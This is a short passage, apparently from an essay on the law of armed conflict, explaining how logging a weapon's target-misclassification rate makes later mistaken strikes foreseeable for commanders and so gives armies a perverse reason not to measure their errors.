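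The law judges commanders by the information reasonably available to them when they act, as Wood explains. An army that logs the objects its software classifies, and checks a sample of the results, will know that a certain weapon misidentifies, say, one harvester in ten as a tank. Its commanders can then no longer treat the next strike on a harvester as unforeseeable. Commanders without such records must still do everything feasible to verify their targets, but they have a better excuse for a mistaken strike, which gives armies a perverse reason not to measure their errors.
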